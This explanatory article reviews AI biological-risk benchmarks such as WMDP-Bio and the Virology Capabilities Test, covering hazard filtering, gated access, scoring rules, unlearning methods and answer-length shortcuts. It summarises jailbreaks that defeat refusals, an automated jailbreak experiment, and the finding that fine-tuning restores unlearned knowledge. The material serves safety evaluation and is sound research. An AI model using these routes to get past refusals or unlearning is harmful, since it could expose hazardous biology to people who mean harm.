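# Gated benchmarks and hazard-filtered public question sets for measuring what AI knows about dangerous biology

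## Why scores on AI biological knowledge are hard to check

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn a great deal of biology from their training text. Most of that knowledge is useful to students, doctors and laboratories, but some of it could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers therefore test what their models know before release and publish some of the scores. They also use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put stricter protections around its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons.

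Much of this testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the published biological-risk tests of eight developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg value benchmarks because their scores can be compared between companies and over time. Such comparisons assume that the scores came from the same test, run in the same way, but people who work for neither the developer nor the makers of the test often cannot find out whether that is true.

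### One score, and what it takes to check it

In November 2025, xAI reported in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* that Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with a human score of 22%. The test covers fixing problems in virus laboratories, and its makers share the questions only on request. To check the score, an outsider needs the questions, the answer key, the prompt used to present each question, the scoring rule and the exact version of the model.

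Scores reported under the same test name can be based on different questions. xAI used only the questions without images and did not say how many there were. In an April 2026 assessment, SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit behind the test, described it as having 322 questions, many with images. By July 2026, a revised version had 279 questions, 107 of them text-only. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company's model Beam scored 52% on those 107. SecureBio had reported 52.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the full set, including images. Because the question sets differ, the matching scores are almost no help in judging which model knows more virology. Beam also scored 61% on a sister test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so "61% on a virology test" could refer to either xAI's or Reflection AI's result.

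The experts who write answer keys make mistakes, and a wrong key marks correct answers wrong. Only someone with both the questions and the key can find these errors. When questions call for written answers, the key is a rubric, and different graders could score the same answers differently. For example, Reflection AI ran Beam on World Class Biology, a SecureBio test of rare expert knowledge with free-form answers, and had a jury of three other language models decide by majority vote whether each answer was correct.

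Small details of the prompt can also change a score. Reflection AI used Inspect, an open-source testing program whose prompt instructs a model to finish with the word ANSWER and its choice, shown as a placeholder that begins with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the program then counted clear answers as missing. Reflection AI reported removing the sign before scoring. xAI wrote that it ran Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt, the instructions the model receives in the finished product, and that it removed safeguards for the tests of dangerous knowledge. In the earlier Grok 4, some of the safeguards were in the system prompt, so a reader cannot tell which instructions Grok 4.1 had during the virology test.

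The scoring rule makes a larger difference. Reflection AI printed its rule in full. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and the model must pick out all the correct ones. If $S_i$ is the set of correct statements for question $i$, $\hat{S}_i$ the set that the model selected, and $N$ the number of questions, then

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{S}_i = S_i].$$

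The bracketed term equals 1 when the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so a model that finds three of four correct statements and adds no false one scores zero. Blind guessing rarely succeeds under this rule, because four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023. On a question with one right option out of four, a guess succeeds a quarter of the time. xAI called the test "multiple-choice" and gave no scoring rule. Its 61% would be a much stronger result under exact matching than under a rule that gives partial credit.

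Refusals complicate the scoring further, because many models decline questions that look dangerous. Evaluators can count a refusal as a wrong answer, as Reflection AI did on the virology test, or report a refusal-corrected score, which is accuracy on only the questions the model answered. In SecureBio's tests, this choice reverses the ranking of two models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but had a higher refusal-corrected score than GPT-5.5, which answered nearly all of them. If refusals count as wrong answers, Opus 4 scores below 10% and GPT-5.5 scores 64.7%.

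Outsiders most easily lose track of exactly which version of a model was tested. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists Grok 4's score on the virology test as 0.60 through the business interface and 0.71 in the consumer web product. The web version may have had search or other tools, but xAI did not explain the 11-point gap. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) then listed the same Grok 4 at 0.55, again without explanation, while its scores on four other biology benchmarks did not change. xAI specified text-only questions in its 2025 cards but not in the 2026 card, so it may have switched to the full set with images. A new prompt or a changed scoring rule would explain the lower score equally well.

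Developers also replace the model behind a product name. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found that the version of Grok 4.6 then available did significantly better on a benchmark of biosecurity refusals than versions it had tested earlier. Tests run before a model's release can be hard to repeat too. SecureBio had access to two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. It disclosed these conditions, but the public can't repeat the test because nobody outside OpenAI can use those versions any more. By contrast, Reflection AI released its model Beam for download, so anyone who obtains the questions can rerun the test.

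### What a repeated score leaves open

If an outsider obtains all five items, reruns the test and gets 61%, the developer reported the score honestly. There are still two main reasons to doubt that the score measures dangerous knowledge.

One reason these scores are hard to check is that the questions may be stand-ins. A proxy benchmark asks safer questions, and its scores are meant to indicate knowledge too dangerous to test in public. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents such a test and cautions that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon, although a low score makes it likely that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker.

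The other reason is contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. It inflates the score because the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. Running the test again does not help, since the model will recall the same answers. An outsider would need to search the training data, which developers seldom allow, or test the model on a held-out set, meaning questions the benchmark's makers keep unpublished to check scores on the published ones. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI named public internet data among its training sources, along with data from third parties, users and contractors. It mentioned removing duplicates and classifying the data, but did not mention checking for benchmark questions.

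### Why the makers do not simply publish everything

Publishing the questions and answer key would make scores much easier to check, but test makers hold back partly because of information hazards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this term in a 2011 paper for risks that arise when the spread, or possible spread, of true information could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Gregory Lewis and colleagues argued that information was overtaking physical materials as the main security concern in biology, and that scientists should weigh how much a finding would help well-meaning people against how much it would help people who mean harm.

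Specialists have checked the answer to each question in a benchmark, so a public set of the most dangerous questions would also be a short, reliable guide to causing harm. Li and colleagues cited Lewis's paper when they explained that they had not written such a set because a direct collection of sensitive knowledge would make attackers more capable.

Benchmark makers lock question sets to limit both information hazard and contamination, so the two reasons can be confused. A question is an information hazard if it gives away a dangerous technique, because the wrong person could read it and cause harm even if no model ever trains on it. Contamination happens when a model trains on the test questions. Even a harmless question about the life cycle of a moss can be contaminated if it appears with its answer on a web page that developers copy, and the next model's score on it then means little.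 Makers have to choose their readers to limit the hazard, but they can limit contamination with any number of readers, provided that none of them posts the text where developers collect data. They can also write new questions when the old ones leak.

### Four states of release

Makers of benchmarks have settled on four arrangements, and each one leaves an outsider able to check different things.

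The simplest way to make scores checkable is to publish the whole test. Anyone can then read the questions, find errors in the answer key and run the test on any model they can access. They can also look for shortcuts that give the right answer without the knowledge being tested, such as choosing the longest option. But publication also puts the questions where developers gather training data, so they may end up in a model's training set, a problem called contamination.

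Some benchmark makers publish their questions only after hazard filtering, which removes those that experts judge dangerous. Outsiders can examine the remaining questions as thoroughly as in a fully public set. But they can't see the removed ones, so they can't check what may matter most, which is whether a model that does well on the published questions would also have done well on the missing ones. Li and colleagues accepted this limitation because they think private testing holds back research on measuring and reducing misuse by leaving most researchers with nothing to work with.

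In the third arrangement, a gated benchmark, the makers give the questions only to people or organisations that ask and are accepted. Accepted researchers can check nearly everything, but everyone else has to compare their reports. Such comparisons are somewhat informative when several parties run the same test, and more so when one party tests many models in the same way. SecureBio, for example, computes every score on its public dashboard with one standard procedure, so differences in prompt or scoring should not explain the gaps between models there, though readers still have to trust SecureBio. Company documents can obscure the restriction on access. xAI listed the Virology Capabilities Test among "several public benchmarks", but the test's question set is not public, although the paper about it is.

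The last arrangement is to withhold the test entirely. Readers then get a score and a description, and can do little more than look for contradictions. Ho and Berg looked for them in an Anthropic trial of uplift, which is how much better a person does with an AI model than without it. People with only the internet had scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant added risk seemed to be five times that baseline, or 125%. Anthropic had published neither the grading rubric nor the range of possible scores, so Ho and Berg could not tell whether the threshold could be reached.

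Ho and Berg granted that some of the secrecy guards against misuse, but doubted that this explains all of it, since knowing the range of a scale doesn't help an attacker. Developers also have a motive to test lightly, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delay, so Ho and Berg would trust outside evaluators more.

Withholding a test also makes honest mistakes harder to find. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that a settings error had affected a test reported in earlier model cards. The test was meant to use several thousand harmful requests in six languages, but only the English ones had run. xAI corrected the figures and disclosed the error. Nobody outside xAI could have caught the error, because the company had never shared the requests.

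A question set's status as gated or withheld can change. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's account of its year, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) counted World Class Biology among the organisation's non-public benchmarks. Later in 2026, Reflection AI was running a version of it that SecureBio had shared.

Six benchmarks come up again and again in arguments about these arrangements:

- WMDP-Bio is the biology part of Li and colleagues' benchmark, a public multiple-choice set from which the makers removed hazardous items.
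- LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests everyday research skills in biology, such as reading figures and finding faults in laboratory protocols.
- GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that its authors wrote to resist a web search.
- World Class Biology, from SecureBio, sets research problems that call for knowledge only a handful of specialists have, and asks for free-form answers.
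- The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical work in virus laboratories, including know-how that seldom reaches print.
- BioTIER, also from SecureBio, mixes requests that a model should refuse with requests that it should answer, and measures how well the model tells them apart.

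## WMDP-Bio, a public question set with the hazardous items removed

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, each with four options and one right answer. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI led the project and released the questions in March 2024. More than twenty academic institutions, consultants and companies took part, according to Li and colleagues. The questions cost over $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 each.

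Li and colleagues thought earlier tests were too narrow as well as secret. Developers ran private, largely manual checks on a few routes to harm, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon from start to finish. A model that can't help with those routes may still help an attacker who takes another one. A broad set of questions that a computer can score covers more routes, and any research group can rerun it on each new model.

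WMDP-Bio was also meant as a target for unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge. Developers mainly rely on training models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get past refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. Developers can also remove dangerous text from the training data, but a user who can fine-tune the model (train it further on new text) can put the knowledge back. If unlearning worked, a jailbroken model would have no dangerous knowledge to reveal. Researchers developing unlearning methods had no public benchmark to test whether their methods worked.

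Because of this second use, Li and colleagues chose mainly offensive knowledge for the test. A method that also erased defensive knowledge, such as biosafety practice, would hurt legitimate users.

Because the questions are public, the test is easy to run. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a page in the UK government's open collection of ready-made tests, gives a one-line command for running the biology questions on a chosen model. The model has to write out the letter of its answer, so a refusal scores zero. Li and colleagues instead took whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable as its answer, so it could not refuse. Anyone who doubts a published figure can run both procedures and compare the results.

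### Precursors, neighbours and components

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is ordinary biology, which a model should keep, and the highest is directly dangerous material, such as a complete recipe for a pathogen. WMDP's questions test the middle level, which is knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous material.

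A precursor is something a person would normally learn on the way to the dangerous knowledge. The WMDP paper gives the example of research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, in which scientists make an existing pathogen more transmissible or more virulent to study it. The paper treats this research as a precursor to developing new viruses, and expects a model that unlearns the research to lose much of the knowledge that builds on it.

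The WMDP Benchmark illustrates the neighbour approach with chemistry. A topic such as obtaining materials includes both harmless and very sensitive questions, so the benchmark uses questions close to the boundary between them. Its example for the component approach is a cyberweapon, which needs a payload, a trigger and a way of spreading. Questions about each part are less dangerous than instructions for the whole. Some parts also have innocent uses, so the benchmark covers only those that are mainly offensive.

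These relationships support different conclusions from a score. A model that knows every component may still be unable to put them together. A model that knows neighbouring facts has probably read the same kind of literature as one that knows the dangerous facts, but that link is only statistical. The precursor argument seems the firmest, since students can rarely do advanced work without the basics. However, language models do not learn in that order and can pick up an isolated advanced fact from one document without the background, so a gap in precursor knowledge makes dangerous knowledge less likely without ruling it out.

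### What the six categories cover

To choose biology topics, Li and colleagues started from the stages an attacker would go through. The attacker forms a plan, designs an agent, builds it, tests it, learns from the results and repeats the cycle until release. The published counts for the categories based on these stages changed between the first release and the revised one:

| Category | What the questions are about | First release | Revised release |
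|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use virology | Virus research with both medical and harmful uses | 240 | 228 |
| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Published research on making pathogens more transmissible or virulent | 281 | 233 |
| Viral vector research | Engineered viruses that carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy | 345 | 228 |
| Expanding access | Ways around the controls on obtaining pathogens | 152 | 135 |
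| Bioweapons and bioterrorism; reverse genetics and easy editing | Past weapons programmes and attacks; reconstructing and altering viruses | 502 together | 449 together |
| **Total** | | **1,520** | **1,273** |

For the planning stage, Li and colleagues used the history of biological weapons, research on enhanced pathogens and work on viral vectors. Including viral vectors was a debatable choice. They acknowledged how much vector research helps gene therapy, but thought that giving the general public wide access to it would do little good and could do harm. Vector questions make up 18% of the revised biology set, so knowledge of a field that many hospitals and companies work in can raise a model's score considerably.

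The building stage draws on reverse genetics, the techniques for reconstructing viruses, and on expanding access. The authors considered these questions safe to publish because a person with little skill could find most of the knowledge through routine online searches. But if a search engine supplies the answers, a model that knows them gives an attacker little extra help. The questions' value therefore depends on whether models that know the easily found material also tend to know the harder material.

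Questions about laboratory assays, which measure the characteristics of a virus, cover the testing and learning stages. The WMDP paper does not match any category to the design stage.

WMDP-Bio deliberately covers some topics thinly. On the release of an agent, the authors relied on the historical questions and added nothing about releasing potential pandemic pathogens, because that information was too sensitive. Anthrax and other highly lethal agents that do not spread from person to person get limited coverage because the authors expected most new risk to come from engineered agents that do spread. They also wrote that a public benchmark could not even list every area of dual-use biology, and they did not name the areas they left out. A model with unusual strength in one of those areas would get no credit for it on WMDP-Bio.

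Critics of knowledge tests often argue that equipment and materials limit attackers more than knowledge does. Li and colleagues replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease those shortages, that some knowledge helps people get around them, and that even if the shortages remain, knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected harm. These are good reasons to test knowledge, but they don't establish how much of the total risk depends on it, so a WMDP-Bio score cannot be converted into a probability of an attack.

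### How the authors filtered the questions

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each one. Hazard filtering then took place in this order:

1. Subject experts flagged any question that they thought contained sensitive information, each using their own view of the risks. The team dropped every flagged question immediately.
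2. Most of the experts' concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined each question in those fields and decided whether it was sensitive.
3. With help from outside lawyers, the team assessed the publication against two sets of US export-control rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and military technology, and the Export Administration Regulations cover items that also have civilian uses.

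The team withheld 122 biology questions as a result of this process. The first release had 1,520, so the withheld questions made up about 7% of the combined total.

The process guarded against a single expert missing something, since one flag was enough to remove a question and two more reviewers checked every biology question that remained. But the experts in the first round used their own ideas of risk. Li and colleagues did not publish a common definition of a sensitive question or a rule for cases where the two later reviewers disagreed. Another team could follow the same steps and remove different questions.

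The reviewers also judged questions one at a time, while an attacker could read the whole set. More than a thousand checked questions, sorted by topic, indicate which areas worry specialists, even if no single answer is dangerous. The authors conceded that the benchmark could inadvertently serve as a roadmap for misuse, and offered the filter as a way to reduce that risk.

### Why the set shrank from 4,157 questions to 3,668

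The version Li and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2024 had 3,668 questions, 489 fewer than the March release. The 122 withheld questions do not explain the difference, because the team had removed them before March. In an appendix on the update, the team explains why it replaced its unlearning method, but not why it dropped questions.

A second round of hazard filtering probably doesn't explain the removals, because biology lost 247 questions, computer security lost 238 and chemistry lost only 4. The experts' earlier concerns had centred on biology and chemistry, so another search for sensitive material should have removed more questions from chemistry than from computer security. Most of the computer-security losses came from two large groups of questions that ask a model to interpret program code. In biology, almost half the losses came from viral vector research.

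The scores suggest that the dropped biology questions were easier than average. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% on the first biology set and 63.7% on the revised one. If the team only removed questions and did not change the scoring, the model must have answered about 75% of the dropped ones correctly. The same calculation for Yi-34B, a larger open model, gives about 81%, compared with 75.3% on the questions that remained. This would fit a clean-up of easy or repetitive questions but does not prove there was one.

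The change affects model comparisons less than the totals suggest, since both models' scores moved by less than two points. Still, a biology score from March 2024 and one from later that year come from different tests.

### What the 122 withheld questions can prove

Li and colleagues judged 122 questions too sensitive to publish, which gave them a held-out set of the knowledge that WMDP-Bio is meant to approximate. If WMDP-Bio is a good proxy, a model should do about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, and unlearning the proxy material should lower both scores. They tested this with their own unlearning methods, first CUT and then a simpler successor called RMU.

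RMU retrains a few of a model's layers so that, when the model reads text on the unwanted topic, its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) move towards a large random vector and lose their usual meaning. A second part of the training keeps the activations on ordinary text close to what they were. The method minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert M(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert M(x_r) - M_0(x_r) \rVert^2,$$

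where $M$ and $M_0$ are the activations of the altered and original models at one layer, $x_f$ is text to forget, $x_r$ is text to retain, $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the training protects other knowledge. CUT had steered the activations from "expert" towards "novice", but the authors found that its effect came from making the activations larger, whatever the direction.

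RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the public biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Three earlier unlearning methods lowered the same model's biology score by less, and its MMLU score by between 7 and 17 points.

To check the withheld questions, Li and colleagues scored Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B before and after unlearning with CUT. They reported that both models had similar accuracy on the private and public questions at each stage, and showed the private results in a chart. Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on the public questions before CUT and 29.3% after it, so its private scores should have been near 65% and 30%. Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

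The two scores can be called "similar" only roughly, because one of them comes from just 122 questions. The 95% margin of error on a score $p$ over $n$ questions is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a score of 63.7% on 122 questions, that is 8.5 points, or about ten questions. The margin on the 1,273 public questions is 2.6 points. Even if the two observed scores matched exactly, the model's true accuracy on the two kinds of question could differ by up to about 9 points.

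The drop of more than 30 points is far too large to be chance, so unlearning from published papers did remove the models' ability to answer questions that experts considered too sensitive to print. This result is useful to a company that wants to remove such knowledge without collecting it. It is weaker support for WMDP-Bio as a measuring instrument, because RMU also erased harmless knowledge. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, close to guessing, while its WMDP chemistry score did not change. Unlearning seems to have removed knowledge of virology in general, in which case nearly any set of virology questions, dangerous or not, would have shown the same fall.

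The scores before unlearning are more informative about the proxy, but they come from only two models. Yi-34B did better than Zephyr-7B on the public questions, and each model's similar accuracy on the private questions implies that Yi-34B did better on those too. The two models also rank in the same order on ordinary college biology questions from MMLU, where Yi-34B scored 88.9% and Zephyr-7B 68.1%.

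The same team wrote both question sets in the same format, so any habit that made answers guessable could have raised both scores equally. The texts used for unlearning also included the papers the team had used to write the public questions. If the withheld questions came from those papers too, the unlearning had targeted their sources directly.

Agreement across many models would be much stronger evidence. A convincing study would run several dozen models of different sizes and origins on both sets and test whether public scores predict private scores better than general biology scores do. It would also need more than 122 hazardous questions to distinguish models that are a few points apart. Only people with access to the withheld questions could run it.

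### Why a low score and a high score mean different things

Li and colleagues found a low score reassuring but did not take a high one as proof of danger, partly because models may have memorised the material. They wrote many of the biology questions from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training, so a model can recognise the right option without understanding it. Multiple-choice questions also do not show whether a model would give an attacker the information in a useful form when needed.

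This makes WMDP-Bio better suited to screening than to diagnosis. The WMDP paper suggests treating a score above some threshold as a reason for closer testing, such as having biosecurity experts probe the model by hand. A screening test can tolerate false alarms but should not miss dangerous models, so the more important part of the paper's claim is that a low score is reassuring.

That reassurance is reasonable for a small model that never learned much biology, but weaker for a model that has gone through unlearning, because the knowledge might still be inside it. In one of two tests for hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the altered models' internal activations, using half of the questions, and then checked whether it could pick the right answers to the other half. The classifier did only slightly better than chance.

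They also ran an automated jailbreak, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, against Yi-34B. The original model complied in fewer than 50 steps, while the altered one was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. The experiment used only one biology prompt and one computer security prompt, which is too few to measure how well the altered model resists such attacks in general.

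Li and colleagues unlearned computer-security knowledge from another small open model, Mistral-7B, and its performance recovered when they fine-tuned it on the texts that had guided the unlearning. They did not report the same experiment for biology, but they accepted that anyone who can download a model's weights can restore unlearned information. A low score for such a model describes the released version and may not hold after an attacker retrains it. Li and colleagues warned that relying on WMDP alone could create a "false sense of model safety after unlearning".

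Leading models no longer get the low scores on WMDP-Bio that would be reassuring. GPT-4 had already scored 82.2% on the biology questions when tested in 2024. For models at that level, the benchmark can still measure how well unlearning works, but it cannot rule out dangerous knowledge in a model that has not gone through unlearning.

### A restricted collection of public papers

An unlearning method needs a forget corpus, a collection of texts about the knowledge to be removed. For biology, Li and colleagues assembled papers from PubMed, the public index of biomedical research, including the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. They left out the questions themselves to test whether a model could unlearn a whole field from a sample of texts about it. AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* gives a security reason for leaving out the most hazardous information,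 which is that others could leak or steal a collection of it.

The authors also built a matching collection of general biology papers to represent the knowledge a method should preserve. They released it but did not use it in their main experiments, because their method worked better with Wikipedia text that had little in common with the biology papers. They acknowledged that, as a result, the method could not precisely separate what to remove from what to keep, and they encouraged others to try the biology collection. The loss of introductory virology is one sign of this imprecision.

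Anyone can read the questions, but the biology forget corpus is available only on request. Applicants fill in an online form run by SecureBio, which helped build the benchmark. They give their name, email address and institutional affiliations, or "N/A" if they have no affiliation, along with the names and affiliations of all collaborators who might have access. Academics are asked to include the head of their research group. Applicants agree not to share the corpus with anyone not listed on the form without explicit permission, and are asked to write in if they have not received it within 24 hours.

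CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* collection page on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site, now lists a biology forget corpus of about 24,500 entries, last updated in May 2025. The corpus may not be open to everyone, because datasets on the site can have their own access conditions.

The restriction cannot keep the papers' contents secret, because the papers are already published. It also does little against contamination, because the questions and answers are public and the authors assumed that the source papers were probably in models' training data.

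It does protect the selection. Experts decided which papers bear on the hazardous topics, and an attacker with their list would not have to find those papers. This would help a human reader only modestly, since nobody can absorb 24,500 texts quickly. The corpus would be more useful to someone training a model. The computer-security experiment showed that training on a forget corpus can restore what unlearning removed, and the biology collection would probably work the same way. It might also strengthen a model that had never undergone unlearning, although Li and colleagues did not test that.

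An attacker could still build a rough substitute, because the categories are public, PubMed is searchable, and the public questions contain enough detail for a determined reader to find some of the papers behind them. The form therefore slows a capable attacker somewhat and gives SecureBio a record of who asked for the data, but it would do little to stop an applicant who was willing to lie.

The restriction also makes work harder for legitimate researchers, who still use the corpus. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) used the WMDP texts to compare unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and a smaller model. On both models, a method called UUE lowered the biology and computer-security scores further than RMU did and kept slightly more general knowledge. Anyone who wants to check the biology result has to obtain the same texts on SecureBio's terms or find a substitute that may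 change the outcome.

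## Shortcuts in WMDP-Bio and the subsets made to remove them

Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest of the four options, compared with about 25% for random guessing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether removing dangerous biology from a model's training text keeps the model ignorant of it. The team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The questions are public, so the team could check them for faults without permission.

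The correct answers in multiple-choice tests are often longer than the wrong ones, probably because writers qualify the right option to make it indisputable and leave the others vague. The computer-security part of WMDP may have the same problem. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 questions from that part after an attack meant to restore unlearned knowledge. Accuracy rose on 21 of them, and the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those, compared with 14% of the other seven. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from guessing by answer length rather than from recovered knowledge, although the sample is tiny.

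### Dropping the questions that models can guess

O'Brien and colleagues showed three open models the four options for each question without the question itself. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP was released, so it is unlikely to have memorised the published answers.

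All three models were right on 405 questions, or 32% of the set. If their correct answers had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 180, so the cues probably lie in the questions themselves. The team dropped the 405 and called the remaining 868 the Robust subset.

Some guessable questions remain in the subset, because a question is kept if at least one of the three models misses it. The published figures imply that the three models still chose the correct answer to 34%, 29% and 27% of the 868 questions without seeing the question. A stronger model might notice cues that these three missed.

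The rule may also remove questions that do test biology, because a model can use what it knows to answer from the options alone, for example by ruling out three false statements about viruses. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) analyses the written reasoning of models that saw only the options. Some of the reasoning relied on shallow cues, such as one number looking different from the rest. In other cases the models recalled facts, rejected options that contained errors, or worked out what the missing question probably was and answered it. Correct answers relied on shallow cues less often than wrong ones did.

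*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, applies a stricter rule. It flags a shortcut only if models can answer from the options alone and the question they reconstruct from those options differs from the real one. This rule would probably have kept some of the 405 dropped questions.

### Scoring each answer separately

The team's other repair is a cloze test, in which evaluators give the model the question followed by just one of the four possible answers at a time. They measure how predictable each answer is to the model and count the most predictable one as its choice.

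The measure is length-corrected perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on what came before. For an answer $a$ made of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ after a question $q$,

$$\text{perplexity}(a \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right).$$

A low perplexity means that the model gives the answer a high average probability per token. Suppose the question is where a moss makes its spores, and each word is one token. The wrong answer "roots" has a probability of 0.1, so its perplexity is 10. The words of the right answer, "capsule on a stalk", have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.02. On raw probability, the wrong answer would be chosen because it is shorter. Perplexity corrects for length by dividing the log-probability by the number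 of tokens. The right answer has a perplexity of about 2.7, so it is chosen.

Some questions make no sense without their options, such as those that include "all of the above." O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's model o3 to find 197 of these and removed them from the full set, leaving the 1,076 questions of the Verified Cloze subset. At least 208 of the 405 guessable questions remain, but a model that doesn't see the options together can't guess by comparing them.

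Cloze scoring may still give long answers some advantage, because their later words are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. A model may also lose the point when it knows the answer but would word it differently from the question writer.

### Models that never read the material

To see what affects the scores, O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about dual-use biology.

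To build the filter, the team used a language model to extract technical terms from the papers in WMDP's restricted forget corpus. After checks, the list had 6,178 terms. The strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents and discarded only about half as many as the strong filter did.

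In one of the team's checks, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were on target. Filtering still did little or no harm to general ability. The average score on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

The scores on WMDP-Bio were as follows:

| Training text | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | Robust subset (868) | Verified Cloze subset (1,076) |
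|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |

Both filtered models were indistinguishable from guessing on the cloze subset, although they scored about 15 points above chance on the full set, which looks like a fair amount of leftover knowledge. On the full set, they scored lower than the longest-answer rule, which the unfiltered model beat by only seven points.

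The filtered models might have done badly because the filter had also removed multiple-choice tests, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU, which they had first screened with the word list. On the Robust subset, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at almost ten points, so the filtered model probably did lack the knowledge. The appendix that describes this check doesn't report it for the cloze subset.

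It is harder to tell whether the filtered models also lack the more hazardous knowledge that the questions stand in for, because the filter, like the unlearning in Li and colleagues' experiments, targeted the test's own sources. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports that 92.9% of the correct answers in WMDP-Bio share at least one longer word with the corpus, though many of these matches may be coincidental. The 122 questions that Li and colleagues withheld would make a better test, but O'Brien and colleagues used only public WMDP questions.

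### The best safeguard depends on the format

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is applied after training. Like RMU, circuit breaking retrains a model so that its internal activations become scrambled when it reads about an unwanted topic. It lowered scores slightly more than filtering on the Robust subset, but slightly less on the cloze subset. Which method worked better also depended on the question format when the team attacked the models by manipulating their activations.

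This is probably because filtering removes facts but leaves a model's test-taking skill intact, so it can still eliminate implausible options. Circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes biology text, including the options, so the model also becomes worse at guessing. Such disruption would also explain why RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score to 31% on the full set, well below the score of the longest-answer rule, since a model that had lost only its biology knowledge should still have picked up some of the cues.

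Two other results from the study suggest that multiple-choice scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. The attacks on activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The team also had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget corpus with false biology and added the result to a filtered model's training. They expected scores to fall, but on most tests scores were more likely to rise. They guess that the false text made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at exploiting the multiple-choice format.

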